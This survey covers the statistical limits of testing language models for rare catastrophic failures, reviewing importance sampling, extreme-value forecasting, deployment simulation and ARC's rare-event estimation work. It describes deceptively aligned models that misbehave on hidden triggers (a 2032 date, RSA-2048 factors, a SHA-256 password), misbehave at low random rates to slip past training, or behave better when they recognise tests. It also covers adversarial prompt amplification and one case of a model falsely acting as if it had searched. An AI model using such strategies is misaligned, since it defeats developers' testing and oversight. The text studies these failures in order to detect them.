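For example, K = 10⁶ covers an attacker who draws a million candidate messages from the tested distribution and sends the one that looks most harmful. The attacker can send message x only if it was among the draws, which has probability at most 10⁶ × p(x). An attacker who improves messages step by step, or who knows something about the model, can do much better.

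Learning theorists study opponents with the same kind of limit. *Oracle-Efficient Online Learning for Beyond Worst-Case Adversaries* (2022) defines a distribution as σ-smooth if it gives no set of inputs more than 1/σ times the set's probability under the uniform distribution, so K = 1/σ. The opponent may pick a new σ-smooth distribution at every step, after seeing everything that has happened. If ε is the failure probability in testing, each use still fails with probability at most Kε whatever came before, so by the union bound the chance of any failure in T uses is at most TKε. *Decision Making in Changing Environments* (2025) also lets the opponent choose a base distribution other than the uniform one, as long as it is fixed in advance, and keep it secret from the learner. A developer who wants to use the bound has to know the base distribution, because the tests have to cover that distribution.

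Bounding the density ratio by a single number K can be too pessimistic. *Characterizing Online and Private Learnability under Distributional Constraints via Generalized Smoothness* (2026) uses a weaker condition, that sets of inputs that are rare enough under the base distribution must stay rare under every distribution the opponent may use. For example, suppose inputs numbered 1 to N are equally likely in testing, but in use the first i inputs together have probability √(i/N). Input 1 is then √N times likelier in use than in testing. For 1,000-token prompts, that puts K above 10²³⁴⁹, which makes the density-ratio bound useless. But a set with probability ε in testing has probability at most √ε in use, so a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ in testing becomes at most about 3 in 100,000.

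Both conditions require some knowledge of how inputs will change, and a small oversight can void the guarantee. Suppose the valve controller's commands include a pressure reading, which the test rig gives to three significant figures and the installed sensors give to four. Most real readings then had probability zero in testing, so K is infinite and no test result limits the failure probability in use.

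### An opponent who picks the input

Suppose the developer tests all N inputs equally often, and an opponent can then pick any one input and always send it. That input has probability 1 in use and 1/N in testing, so a bound that covers every possible use needs K = N. To guarantee a failure probability of at most b in use, the developer has to show that it is at most b/N in testing. For any b below 1, this is less than the 1/N that a single failing input would contribute, so even a guarantee of at most one failure in a hundred requires that no input fails.

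If the tests are uneven, K is 1/pₘᵢₙ and the threshold is pₘᵢₙ, the smallest input probability in testing.

An opponent with much less control can have the same effect. If one command fails on the 20-bit controller, an intruder who can make that command K times likelier than in uniform testing raises the failure probability to K/1,048,576. This exceeds a 1% budget once K is above about 10,500. So if an intruder can make any chosen command account for slightly more than 1% of the traffic, the 1% budget is a worst-case guarantee, because meeting it requires that no command fails.

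Anyone can type any message into the assistant. Suppose exactly one 1,000-token prompt leads to catastrophe. One person sending it once in three years would be enough, so the assistant meets the 1% lifetime target only if the chance that anyone ever finds and sends it is below 1%. That chance depends on how hard the prompt is to find, which the failure probability in testing does not measure. The Alignment Research Center points out that users may search for such inputs with more resources than the developer's testers had, and that people often get around the safety training of new systems shortly after release.

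If a system makes random choices, the opponent can pick the input with the highest failure probability, so the failure probability has to stay within the allowed limit for each input separately.

A theorem from 2023 concerns this case. Wolf, Wies and colleagues, in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, proved that, under certain assumptions, a suitable prompt can amplify any behaviour that a language model shows with non-zero probability. They write the model's distribution over texts as a mixture,

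P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊,

where P₋ is a component that behaves badly, P₊ is the rest, and α is the weight of the bad component. A prompt acts as evidence about which component is producing the text. By Bayes' rule, the odds of the bad component after a prompt s are

(α / (1 − α)) × (P₋(s) / P₊(s)).

Suppose α equals the assistant's budget, 9 in 10¹⁵, and each sentence written in the style of P₋ doubles the odds of the bad component. After 47 such sentences the bad component is more likely than not, and after 54 its probability is above 99%. If α were a thousand times smaller, the opponent would need only ten more sentences.

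The proof assumes that the two components stay distinguishable. Whatever text has come before, the next sentence from P₋ must on average favour P₋ by at least a fixed amount. The model must also accept a long enough prompt, and the bad component must keep behaving badly after it. A model that writes exactly like a harmless one until it reads a password breaks the first assumption, because no ordinary sentence shifts the odds between the components. The theorem covers only the model itself, so an external filter might still block the prompt or the answer.

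Later work has mostly changed the assumptions. *Mission Impossible* (Su, Kempe and Ullrich, 2024) uses a different statistical model and also concludes that developers cannot fully prevent such attacks on a model that learned from harmful text. It proposes a change to safety training that made attacks succeed less often in experiments. So a tiny failure probability on ordinary prompts is weak evidence about prompts that an opponent has written.

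### A model that waits for its moment

The opponent can also be the model itself. The Alignment Research Center calls a system *deceptively aligned* if it is malign but pretends to be benign. Such a system can choose which inputs to fail on, even though it doesn't choose the inputs it receives. Its best choice is to fail on inputs that are rare in testing and common later, where the density ratio is highest.

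In *Low probability estimation*, Hilton describes a model that silently checks on every input whether it is 2032 yet, and behaves perfectly until it concludes that it is. Suppose one test document in 10¹⁵ leads the model to that conclusion. Its failure probability in testing is then 10⁻¹⁵, well within the assistant's budget, but it rises to 50% in 2032 if half of all real documents that year lead to the same conclusion. Changing the dates on old newspaper articles may not expose this behavior, because an intelligent model will detect other details that don't fit the new dates.

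A deceptive model doesn't need a trigger. The Alignment Research Center notes that it could misbehave at random, with a probability low enough to get through training but high enough that it eventually misbehaves in use. This is possible because a model usually spends far more time in use than in training. Suppose it misbehaves once in 10¹¹ inputs. The chance of seeing this in a billion training and test inputs is about 1%, but it would happen about 11 times over the assistant's 1.1 trillion uses. Here K is 1, and the only problem is that there were too few tests.

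The Center sees a weakness in models that wait for a trigger. Even a model that is very good at judging whether it is being tested will sometimes be wrong, and a deceptive model that mistakes a test for the real world will try something catastrophic. A benign model is very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by accident, because catastrophic actions are complicated. An estimate of the failure probability can therefore distinguish the two without being accurate, as long as it shows that the model would act catastrophically under some conditions.

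### Testing on a wider distribution

The Center therefore proposes estimating the failure probability on a distribution wide enough to give realistic catastrophic inputs some probability, even a very small one. The developers can do this without finding a catastrophic input, but they need a way to estimate probabilities too small to measure by sampling.

The simplest way to widen a distribution is to add noise to the training inputs. With enough noise, it becomes the uniform distribution, which contains every possible input. Another way is to treat the red team (the people or AI systems that look for failures) as a distribution, because any process that turns random numbers into test inputs defines one. Developers can ask how likely that process is to find a failure, even if it has never found one.

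Hilton suggests randomising the details that testers can't get right. Nobody knows who will be president in 2032, so the test generator fills in a random name and does the same for every other uncertain detail. If it randomises enough of them, some combination may convince the model. An audience member asked why failure probabilities on ordinary inputs should be informative about inputs an adversary picks. Hilton answered that all adversarial training has this problem, because someone has to come up with plausible situations.

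A wider test can still work for ordinary use. If half the test inputs are realistic and half are uniformly random, each realistic input keeps at least half its probability, so K for ordinary use is at most 2. Every possible prompt also has a probability of at least 1/(2N). But to rule out a failing 1,000-token prompt from the random half alone, the developer would have to show a failure probability below 5 × 10⁻⁴⁷⁰⁰.

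Randomising the details gives larger probabilities, but they are still tiny. Suppose a made-up newspaper from 2032 has ten blanks, each with 1,000 plausible fillings, and only one combination convinces the model. Filling the blanks at random succeeds with probability 10⁻³⁰. No feasible amount of sampling will find that combination, so the method depends on being able to estimate such probabilities from the model's internals.

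False positives are the other problem. Strange inputs produce strange outputs, and a catastrophe detector may flag some harmless ones, much as image classifiers mislabel specially altered pictures. Suppose it does so once in 10²⁰ outputs. A benign model then has an estimated failure probability of 10⁻²⁰ and the deceptive model has 10⁻²⁰ + 10⁻³⁰, which are too close to tell apart. The Center acknowledges that detection fails if false positives are more common than a deceptive model's mistakes.

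Some of the failures on a very wide distribution will be real but irrelevant because they require inputs that nobody will ever send. The Center thinks that training these failures away might still make catastrophe less likely in practice. That is plausible for a model that fails by mistake, but if a model misbehaves only when it detects a particular event, this training does little unless the distribution includes something the model would treat as that event.

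### The factors of RSA-2048

Christiano gives an example of a failure triggered by an input that almost no distribution would produce. RSA-2048 is a published 617-digit number, the product of two large primes that nobody has yet found. A computer can check proposed factors in a fraction of a second by multiplying them. In his example, a model behaves well until it reads the two factors, then tries to seize power. It predicts that people will one day have enough computing power to find them.

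A red team could fully understand this plan and still be unable to write the message that sets it off. If the team put random 1,024-bit primes, the size of the factors, into its test messages, each message would have about a one in 10³⁰⁵ chance of containing the right one, because there are about 10³⁰⁵ such primes. That chance is about 10²⁹⁰ times smaller than the assistant's budget. Even if an estimator measured it exactly, training the model to reduce it would achieve nothing, because its effect on training would be negligible next to that of ordinary errors. Once someone publishes the factors, anyone can set off the plan by pasting them into a message.

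This is why Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) requires test distributions flexible enough to include ones that no computer can feasibly sample from. Hilton makes a similar suggestion for hash functions, which turn any text into a short code and are very hard to reverse. One can describe "all inputs whose code is a long string of zeros" without being able to produce any of them, and an estimator might be able to work from the description. For RSA-2048, the description would be "messages with two numbers, both greater than 1, whose product is RSA-2048", and the model would fail on almost all of these messages.

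But someone has to think of RSA-2048 first. A model could use any of countless puzzles and scramble the part of its network that checks the answer. Even if researchers found that part, they might not know whether any input can pass the check. For some hash functions, mathematicians strongly suspect that some input hashes to all zeros, but they haven't proved it.

The Center concedes that wider distributions will not catch every deceptive model. If a model can predict that it will meet a particular input the red team can't produce, the estimate will miss that input. The model might also use a non-mathematical trigger, such as a prediction about society that its developers would never think to make.

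### Knowing as much as the model does

The Center replies that the estimator only has to understand future inputs "as well as the AI system" does. If the model predicts that someone will publish the factors of RSA-2048, the estimator should also give that event a realistic probability instead of 10⁻³⁰⁵. The model can't plan around an input it doesn't predict.

David Matolcsi, who worked at the Center from October 2023 to January 2025, finds this standard unclear. In *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, his critique of the research programme, he asks what such an explanation would explain if it may refer only to the model's beliefs about the world. It might explain only why the model expects to do well, not why it does well.

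Matolcsi distinguishes two meanings of what a model "knows". The model may use an explicit probability when it plans, such as a 30% chance that the factors appear by 2040. Extracting that number when the model has an incentive to conceal it is the old problem of *eliciting latent knowledge*, and methods for estimating rare events don't obviously help. Or the knowledge may be implicit in the trained weights. After more than a year at the Center, Matolcsi still could not explain what it would mean to match this implicit knowledge.

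What a model has learned can also differ from how often things happen. Suppose a model misbehaves only on prompts that are extremely untrue, extremely unnecessary and extremely unkind, and each property appears in 2 out of 10,000 prompts. If the properties are independent, all three coincide in 8 prompts out of 10¹². If they always occur together, they coincide in 2 out of 10,000, which is 25 million times more often. The true rate depends on the people who write the prompts, and the model may never have learned it. This matters a great deal to a developer who has to keep failures, including accidental ones, within a numerical budget, but it matters little when the aim is to catch a model that plans its failures.

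In 2026 a researcher who had returned to the Center replied to Matolcsi in the comments under the critique. The plan is now to learn, separately from the model, the facts about the environment needed to predict how well the model performs in training. Training shapes the model only through this performance, so these facts should include everything the model could have learned about its environment. The method would favor simple facts, such as that "Barack" is usually followed by "Obama", which is simple enough to take as given. The claim that "this model always behaves nicely" would need an explanation, because it is about as complicated as the model itself.

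That is a clearer standard than "what the model knows", and it gives a reason not to accept good behaviour as a brute fact. RSA-2048 is still a difficulty. A model can infer from general knowledge that somebody will probably factor the number, although nothing in its training depended on that. An estimator with the same facts would have to draw the same conclusion. According to the reply, this part of the plan has also had less attention than the rest.

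### From uniform inputs to real ones

The Center's formal work covers much less than its plan. In the plan from *Competing with sampling*, developers keep changing the input distribution D to make catastrophe as likely as possible, while training the model to make it as unlikely as possible. The mathematical principle in the same post uses uniformly random bit strings as inputs, and the post's results concern random directions or normally distributed inputs. The researchers fix each of these distributions before the estimator runs, so nobody is searching for the inputs where the estimate is worst.

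The post's partial answer is to use a generative model that turns random bits into realistic inputs, such as pictures of animals, and to treat the generator and the model under test as one large network with uniform inputs. This is mathematically sound, but the estimate then depends on which inputs the generator produces. If it never produces four-figure pressure readings or the factors of RSA-2048, even an exact estimate for the combined network will miss them. In the discussion under Matolcsi's critique, both sides accepted that someone must train the generator on real data and then explain what it learned.

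The principle also allows part of the input to serve as context, and it requires estimates to be accurate only on average over random contexts. The post says that accuracy for every context would be "too much to ask for", because a context could be an arbitrary computer program. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover an opponent who can choose the context. *ARC's research agenda*, another critique, argues more broadly that the Center avoids the hard part by studying small networks on formal tasks, and that the difficulty returns as soon as real data is involved.

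The Alignment Research Center's 2026 essay *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, which Mike Winer wrote in a personal capacity, trusts samples of real inputs more than samples of a model's behaviour. Winer argues that training has shaped the model's weights to look good to people, and quite possibly to fool them, so researchers shouldn't assume that its unseen behaviour resembles what they have seen. Researchers also have to look at samples to find out how often people ask for homework help, but Winer considers that safe because natural data hasn't been shaped to fool anyone.

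In a simple case, inputs follow a bell curve with a known width and an unknown centre. Researchers estimate the centre from T samples and then calculate the model's average output from its structure. The expected squared error shrinks in proportion to 1/T, just as it would if they ran the model on all T samples, but is smaller than that method's error by a constant factor. Winer says the Center has spent very little time on such problems, though they now look like technical questions the Center can approach.

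This works where no one is working against the developer. Winer makes an exception for data poisoning, in which someone plants misleading examples in the training data. The same exception should cover users who write prompts to break the assistant, because they too adapt to the system. Samples of past inputs also can't show the frequency of something that has never happened, such as an input that contains the factors of RSA-2048.

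*Returning to ARC*, a 2026 post by the Center's returning executive director, describes a hoped-for way around this, which is to explain why a model does well in training. If the explanation is that the model tells the truth only when it believes it is in training, researchers can predict the failure without having the input that would reveal it. The post gives the Center about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its work obsolete. Those goals include separating what a method learns about the environment from what it works out about the model.

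## How small a failure rate testing can establish

The simplest way to estimate a failure rate is to draw inputs at random from the distribution expected in use, run the system on them and count the failures. The number of tests limits how small a rate they can establish, and a developer can calculate that limit before testing.

### The rule of three

If a system fails with probability ε on each use, the chance that n independent random tests all succeed is (1 − ε)ⁿ. For small ε this is almost exactly exp(−nε), which falls to 5% when nε equals the natural logarithm of 20, or about 3.0. So

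n ≈ 3/ε.

If a developer runs 3/ε tests and none fails, the developer can state with 95% confidence that the true failure rate is below ε, because a system with a failure rate of ε or more would pass every test at most 5% of the time. The 95% describes the test procedure, not the probability that this particular system meets the target, which also depends on how plausible that was before the tests. For 99% confidence, the developer needs 4.6/ε tests with no failures. If exactly one test fails, 95% confidence takes about 4.7/ε tests.

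| Rate to establish | Failure-free tests needed | Time at a billion tests a day |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁴ | 30,000 | under 3 seconds |
| 10⁻⁹ | 3 billion | 3 days |
| 9 × 10⁻¹⁵ (the assistant's budget) | 330 trillion | 900 years |
| 10⁻¹⁵ | 3 quadrillion | 8,200 years |

A billion tests a day is as much traffic as the assistant gets from all its users. At a hundredth of a cent each, the 330 trillion tests needed for its budget would cost about $33 billion, and something would still have to judge every answer.

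The 900 years follow from the lifetime target alone. For a deployment of T uses with a lifetime target of δ, the per-use budget is δ/T, so the number of tests is 3T/δ. When δ is 1%, that is 300 tests for every use, whatever the size of the deployment.

A system that only just meets the target will almost certainly fail such a test. A system whose true failure rate is a tenth of the target completes 3/ε tests without a failure 74% of the time. To pass 95% of the time, its failure rate has to be almost 60 times lower than the target.

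A Bayesian calculation gives a similar answer. If every value of ε between 0 and 1 seemed equally plausible before testing, then after n tests without a failure, the chance that the next T uses all succeed is (n + 1)/(n + T + 1). When n equals T, this chance is only about 50%. To reach 99%, the developer needs 99 times as many tests as uses. Someone who starts with more trust in the system needs fewer tests, but has to justify that trust with something other than the tests.

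### When trying every input is cheaper

If all N inputs are equally likely, a single failing input contributes 1/N to the failure rate. Showing that the rate is below 1/N with 95% confidence takes about 3N random tests, while trying every input once takes only N. For the 20-bit controller, that is 3.1 million random tests compared with 1.05 million to try every input.

Random testing is less efficient here because it repeats commands. After 3.1 million random draws, about 52,000 of the controller's commands have never come up, while most others have come up several times. Exhaustive testing tries each command once, so for a deterministic controller it gives certainty with a third as many runs. Random testing takes fewer runs only when the failure rate to be ruled out is above 3/N, where N is the number of possible commands. For this controller, that is about 3 in a million.

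The controller's actual failure budget is 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ per command. By the rule of three, establishing a rate that low takes 28 billion random tests without a failure. A developer who knows that the controller is deterministic and that its N possible commands are equally likely can skip nearly all of these tests, because the failure rate must be either 0 or at least 1/N.

Testing each command once is not enough if the controller makes random choices. Showing with 95% confidence that one command fails at most once in a million tries takes 3 million runs of that command without a failure, or about 3 trillion runs for all the commands. The assistant has 10⁴⁶⁹⁹ possible prompts, so random testing always takes fewer tests than trying every prompt, but the 330 trillion tests it needs are still too many.

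### What safety engineers found in 1993

Flight software engineers ran into the same limit long before anyone deployed a language model. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers a system that has a 10⁻⁹ probability of failing during a ten-hour mission. Such a system would run for an average of 10¹⁰ hours, or about 1.14 million years, before failing. Testing 10,000 copies at once would reduce the average wait for the first failure to about 114 years.

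A typical flight control system reads about ten inputs a second, or 360,000 in ten hours. Butler and Finelli convert the mission requirement into a failure probability of 2.78 × 10⁻¹⁵ per input, which is about a third of the assistant's budget. The two figures are close because both divide a small total risk by a very large number of uses.

They also examined a popular shortcut, in which engineers fix bugs one at a time, watch the failure rate fall, and extrapolate the trend to the finished program. In one experiment, the failure probability per input was 0.98 after the first fix and 0.0008 after the sixth. A straight line fitted to the logarithms of the failure probabilities predicts that the program will meet the requirement after 23 fixes. But the 23rd bug would cause a failure only once in about 10¹⁴ inputs, so finding it would take 340,000 years at ten tests a second. For the six programs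 in the experiment, the time to find the last bug ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years, even assuming that the trend continued.

Running several separately written programs side by side doesn't avoid the problem. Two programs that each fail once in 10⁷ inputs would fail together once in 10¹⁴ if their failures were independent. But no feasible experiment can confirm independence at such rates, because it would have to measure how often both fail at once.

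The exception is a system that runs rarely and can be tested quickly. If a test takes a tenth of a second and the system reads one input a day, the average wait for a failure in testing drops from 1.14 million years to 1.3 years. Butler and Finelli set this case aside because real-time systems seldom run so slowly, but some AI systems do. A model that advises a dam operator once a day for three years answers 1,095 questions. To keep the chance of any failure over those three years to 1%, the model can fail on about 9 questions in a million. Passing 330,000 tests without a failure is enough to establish that rate, though it would be hard to find that many realistic questions about dams.

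Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini published a related analysis the same year, *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. They wrote that the requirements for the most critical software often lie near or beyond the limits of the field, and that the problem is more often showing that software meets them than building software that does. In a later paper, *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood concluded that the reliability anyone can claim with scientific justification is "relatively modest". *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that IEC 61508, an international safety standard, recommends statistical testing but also recognises how hard it is to demonstrate ultra-high reliability that way.

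### Testing where failures are likely

All these figures assume that testers draw inputs exactly as they occur in use. *Importance sampling* drops that assumption. The tester draws inputs from a different distribution, q, that makes failures more common, and then corrects for the change by giving each failure less weight. If p(x) is the probability of input x in the original distribution, then

Pr[failure under p] = average over x drawn from q of (p(x)/q(x)) × F(x),

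where F(x) is 1 if the system fails on x and 0 otherwise. An input that q makes 500 times more likely counts as 1/500 of a failure. The only formal requirement is that q gives some probability to every failing input that can occur under p.

Take a controller with exactly a million equally likely commands, four of which fail, so that ε is 4 × 10⁻⁶. With 10,000 ordinary random tests, the chance of seeing even one failure is about 4%. Suppose the engineers suspect a group of 1,000 emergency commands, and all four failing commands belong to it. They draw half of their tests from this group and half from all commands. Each suspect command then has a probability of

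0.5/1,000 + 0.5/1,000,000 = 0.0005005,

about 500 times its usual one. Around 20 of the 10,000 tests fail, and each failure has a weight of 0.000001/0.0005005, or about 0.002. The estimate is 20 × 0.002/10,000 = 4 × 10⁻⁶, which is correct, with a typical error of about 22%.

Now suppose the engineers suspected the wrong group, and the only failing command lies outside it. There is a 99.5% chance that all 10,000 tests miss that command, which makes the estimate zero. In the remaining 0.5% of cases, the estimate is usually 2 × 10⁻⁴, which is 200 times too high. The estimator is unbiased, because these results average out to the true rate of one in a million, but a single set of tests will almost certainly give an estimate of zero.

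Wu and Hilton measured how well importance sampling works on language models when the right answer is available for comparison. They used three small transformers (the standard design for language models) with one, two and four layers, trained on web text and computer code. The rare event was the model ranking a particular target token as the most likely next token.

In Wu and Hilton's experiments, only the prompt was random. They used eight input distributions, each of which draws every token independently. The distributions included strings of hexadecimal characters, scraps of Python code, jumbled English words, jumbled Spanish, and "He screamed:" or "She screamed:" followed by random capitals. For each model and distribution, they ran 2³² prompts, about 4.3 billion, to measure the probability of each output token. They then picked 256 target tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵.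 At the bottom of that range, 4.3 billion prompts produce the token only about four times, so the value treated as true is itself uncertain by about half.

Each estimation method could make only 2¹⁶ model calls, or 65,536. Even the most common targets would turn up less than once, on average, in that many random prompts. Wu and Hilton compared four methods:

- *Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling* works out how much each possible token, at each position, raises the model's score for the target token. It then draws prompts with more of the helpful tokens, treating every position separately.
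- *Metropolis–Hastings Importance Sampling* takes a random walk through whole prompts, changing one token at a time and favouring prompts with a high score for the target. It can pick up effects that depend on several tokens together.
- *Quadratic Logit Decomposition* doesn't look for failing prompts. It splits the model's internal state on each sample into two parts and recombines parts from different samples, which turns 2¹⁶ samples into 2³² artificial ones.
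- *Gaussian Logit Difference*, a simple baseline, fits a bell curve to the gap between the target's score and the highest score.

The formula p/e − ln(p/e) − 1 scores each estimate e against the true probability p, with zero for a perfect estimate. An estimate ten times too low scores 6.7 and one ten times too high scores 1.4, so the formula penalizes underestimates more than overestimates by the same factor.

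Both importance sampling methods did better than Quadratic Logit Decomposition, which did better than the bell curve method. The bell curve method barely improved on guessing the same number for every token. Of the two importance samplers, the one that treats positions separately did better on the smaller models, and the random walk did better on the larger ones. Wu and Hilton think this is because larger models respond more to combinations of tokens. The results also varied with the type of prompt. For example, the random walk did well on hexadecimal strings, while the other sampler did much better on Spanish.

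These are the smallest probabilities checked in this line of work, but the setting was favourable. A developer who feared one specific token could block it. Wu and Hilton also adjusted each method's raw estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities of the other target tokens. A developer estimating the probability of a real catastrophe has no true values to calibrate against.

### Larger models and realistic failures

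When the prompt is fixed and only the answer is random, importance sampling requires a version of the model that misbehaves more often. Angell and colleagues made one by *activation steering*. They took the average difference between the model's internal activity on harmful and harmless examples and added it to the model's activity as it wrote. They sampled answers from this unsafe version and weighted each harmful one by the original model's probability of writing it divided by the unsafe version's.

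With 500 samples, the method could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000. In tests, it needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct sampling. Its estimates were checked against 10,000 direct samples per request, which can't confirm probabilities much rarer than 1 in 10,000, so the far smaller estimates it also produced remain unconfirmed. The method assumes that the unsafe version of the model gives the same kinds of harmful answer that the original would occasionally give, and that the automated judge recognises them.

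A failure rate estimated for one wording of a request is also a poor guide to the rate for another. Angell and colleagues had another model reword 309 of their harmful requests in 25 ways each, without trying to defeat the safety training. For one request about how to make someone feel inferior because of their gender, the estimated probability that the model Phi-4 would give a harmful answer was 5 × 10⁻¹². For the worst rewording it was 1.5 × 10⁻³, or 300 million times higher, so a developer who tested only the original wording would have missed the problem.

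If the prompts are random too, the tester has to find out which ones cause failures. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) did this for school mathematics problems. It used templates with blanks for names and numbers, each with about 100,000 possible versions, and counted a failure when most of a model's repeated answers were wrong. The failures were concentrated on a few of the values used to fill the blanks. For one template, 82% of the model gpt-oss-20b's failures came from versions in which the fraction of blue balls was 2/7.

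One method starts with random versions of a template, shifts the sampling towards values that caused failures, and repeats this ten times before making the final estimate. In the best case, it reduced the number of runs needed for the same precision by a factor of 156 compared with uniform sampling. Most reductions were by a factor of about 1 to 17, and they were smallest where failures were spread widely. On one template, three models that were all more than 99.9% accurate had failure rates of 0.025%, 0.033% and 0.061%.

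"Five nines" means 99.999% reliability, or one failure in 100,000. For models that never failed on a template in a million draws, Kim and colleagues report an upper limit of 5.3 × 10⁻⁶ on the failure rate, not a measured rate. The limit follows from the rule of three with a stricter confidence level. The draws reused a stored set of 16 to 40 answers per problem, so the limit is weaker evidence than one based on a million fresh answers. With 100,000 equally likely versions, one failure in 100,000 is 1/N, the point at which trying every version once takes fewer runs than random sampling.

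A different method estimates the probability of a rare event in stages. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) introduces a system called RareTrap and uses it to estimate how often a prompt makes a model produce an extremely long or repetitive answer. Suppose the event is an answer of at least 6,000 tokens. RareTrap tries 1,000 random prompts, keeps the 100 with the longest answers, and makes small random changes to them until it has 1,000 prompts whose answers are all about that long. It then keeps the 100 of those with the longest answers and repeats the process. Each stage has a probability of one in ten, and multiplying the stages' probabilities gives the estimated probability of the event.

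For Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, the successive thresholds were 492, 1,022 and 2,243 tokens, and 23.3% of the last set of runs reached 6,000. The estimate is therefore 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.233, or 2.3 × 10⁻⁴. It took 3,700 runs, and ordinary sampling with that many runs would have produced the event about once. Eshra and colleagues reported no smaller rate. They compared four of their other estimates with direct sampling, found good agreement, and claim accuracy only for the range of probabilities these comparisons cover.

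The prompts were 40 tokens long and were generated from random numbers using a second, smaller model's vocabulary. Changing the second model altered some estimates by up to a factor of 100. Eshra and colleagues say their figures are useful for comparing models but are not estimates of how often the behaviour happens in real use.

### Forecasting from small samples and past conversations

When an event is too rare to sample, developers can try to extrapolate from less rare ones. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tested whether the results of 100 to 1,000 prompts can predict the worst result among tens of thousands. For each prompt, they found the probability that the model gives a particular bad answer. Most of these probabilities are small, but a few are much larger, and the largest one grows as the number of prompts increases.

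They convert each P to a score, −log(−log P), and take the ten prompts with the highest scores. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record-breaking events, suggests that for many distributions the logarithm of the share of prompts above a given score falls in a straight line as the score rises. They fit that line to the ten prompts and extend it.

Suppose, as a made-up example, that the worst prompt in 100 has P = exp(−10), or about 0.005%, and the worst in 1,000 has P = exp(−8), or about 0.03%. Along the line, each tenfold increase in prompts multiplies the exponent by 0.8. The worst of 100,000 prompts should then have a P of about 0.6%, and the worst of a trillion about 34%. If the second measurement were exp(−9), the forecast for a trillion prompts would be 3%. Changing one measurement by a factor of less than three therefore changes the forecast by a factor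 of more than ten.

In the main experiment, Jones and colleagues used questions designed to get instructions for making 19 dangerous substances. For four models, they forecast how likely the worst of 10,000 to 90,000 questions was to succeed. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time, but some misses were large, and the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. The forecast was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the prompts. For most of these tests, they used the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which is quick to compute but leaves out every other way of giving the same instructions.

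Here both the prompt and the answer are random, and the forecasts reach about the worst prompt in 100,000. Jones and colleagues expect the method to extend to billions of prompts, since this needs only a slightly longer line on a logarithmic plot. But going from 1,000 test prompts to the assistant's 1.1 trillion uses requires extrapolating across nine orders of magnitude, and the experiments checked at most three. The forecast also requires the prompts in use to come from the same distribution as the test prompts.

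OpenAI has tried to meet that requirement with real conversations. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took users' conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user message, and had the new model write the next reply. Automated graders counted 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as lying about the use of tools. After release, the researchers compared the predicted rates with the rates in actual use. The study drew on about 1.3 million conversations from four releases.

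Most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the real rate, for misbehaviours as rare as one in 100,000 replies. The worst error for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and the real figure was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. Most large errors arose because the simulated environment, including its tools, differed from the real one. Overall, the forecasts scored no better than assuming each rate would stay the same as the previous model's, though they did better for most rates that changed by at least half.

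Replaying real conversations also makes a model less likely to recognise that it is being tested. When Williams and colleagues asked a model to tell tests from real use, it labelled at least 98.9% of conventional safety and capability tests as tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations. The rate for simulated conversations was close to that for real ones. A model that behaves better when it recognises a test can pass any number of obvious tests, and the rule of three then limits only its failure rate in tests.

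The researchers also looked for new kinds of misbehaviour in about 700,000 real conversations with GPT-5.4, and found none. They assumed that their audit would detect a new kind if it occurred at least ten times. For ten occurrences to be likely enough, the expected number had to be 20, so the audit could rule out only new kinds with a rate above 20/700,000, or 2.9 × 10⁻⁵. If a single occurrence had been enough, the limit at the same confidence level would have been about 8 × 10⁻⁶. A catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million, so, as Williams and colleagues say, it would probably not appear.

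| Work | What is random | Smallest rate reached | Assumption beyond the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and Hilton | Prompt | 10⁻⁹, for a single token from a tiny model | The search reaches the prompts that matter |
| Angell and colleagues | Answer to a fixed prompt | About 10⁻⁴ with a direct check | The unsafe version gives the same harmful answers as the original |
| Kim and colleagues | Maths problem and answer | About 3 × 10⁻⁴ measured; limit of 5 × 10⁻⁶ with no failures | Failures are concentrated on a few values |
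| Eshra and colleagues | Prompt | 2 × 10⁻⁴ | Small changes to bad prompts lead to worse ones |
| Jones and colleagues | Prompt and answer | Worst prompt in about 100,000 | The straight line continues |
| Williams and colleagues | Conversation and reply | About 10⁻⁵ | Future conversations and tools resemble the simulated ones |

Apart from the rate in Wu and Hilton's experiment, all of these rates are at least several hundred million times larger than the assistant's budget. Better sampling has reduced the amount of testing needed by a factor of ten or, at best, a few hundred, but testing the assistant against its budget would require a reduction by a factor of hundreds of millions.

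### A trigger that no search can find

More computing power would narrow that gap, but it wouldn't help with a well-hidden trigger. Suppose a model behaves normally unless its prompt contains a secret password. The model stores only the password's code under SHA-256, a widely used hash function, and compares this with the code of each word it reads. A guess that is wrong by one letter has a completely different code, so it looks the same as any other wrong guess.

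Every method in the table that searches for failures depends on some sign that it is getting closer to one. Wu and Hilton's samplers follow small increases in the target's score, but here the score doesn't change until the whole password is right. RareTrap needs prompts that are partly bad, such as ones that produce answers of 2,000 tokens on the way to 6,000, but this model's answers are either normal or catastrophic. Kim and colleagues' method learns from the failures it has already found, and here it never finds one. Jones and colleagues fit a line to the ten worst ordinary prompts, which have nothing to do with the password.

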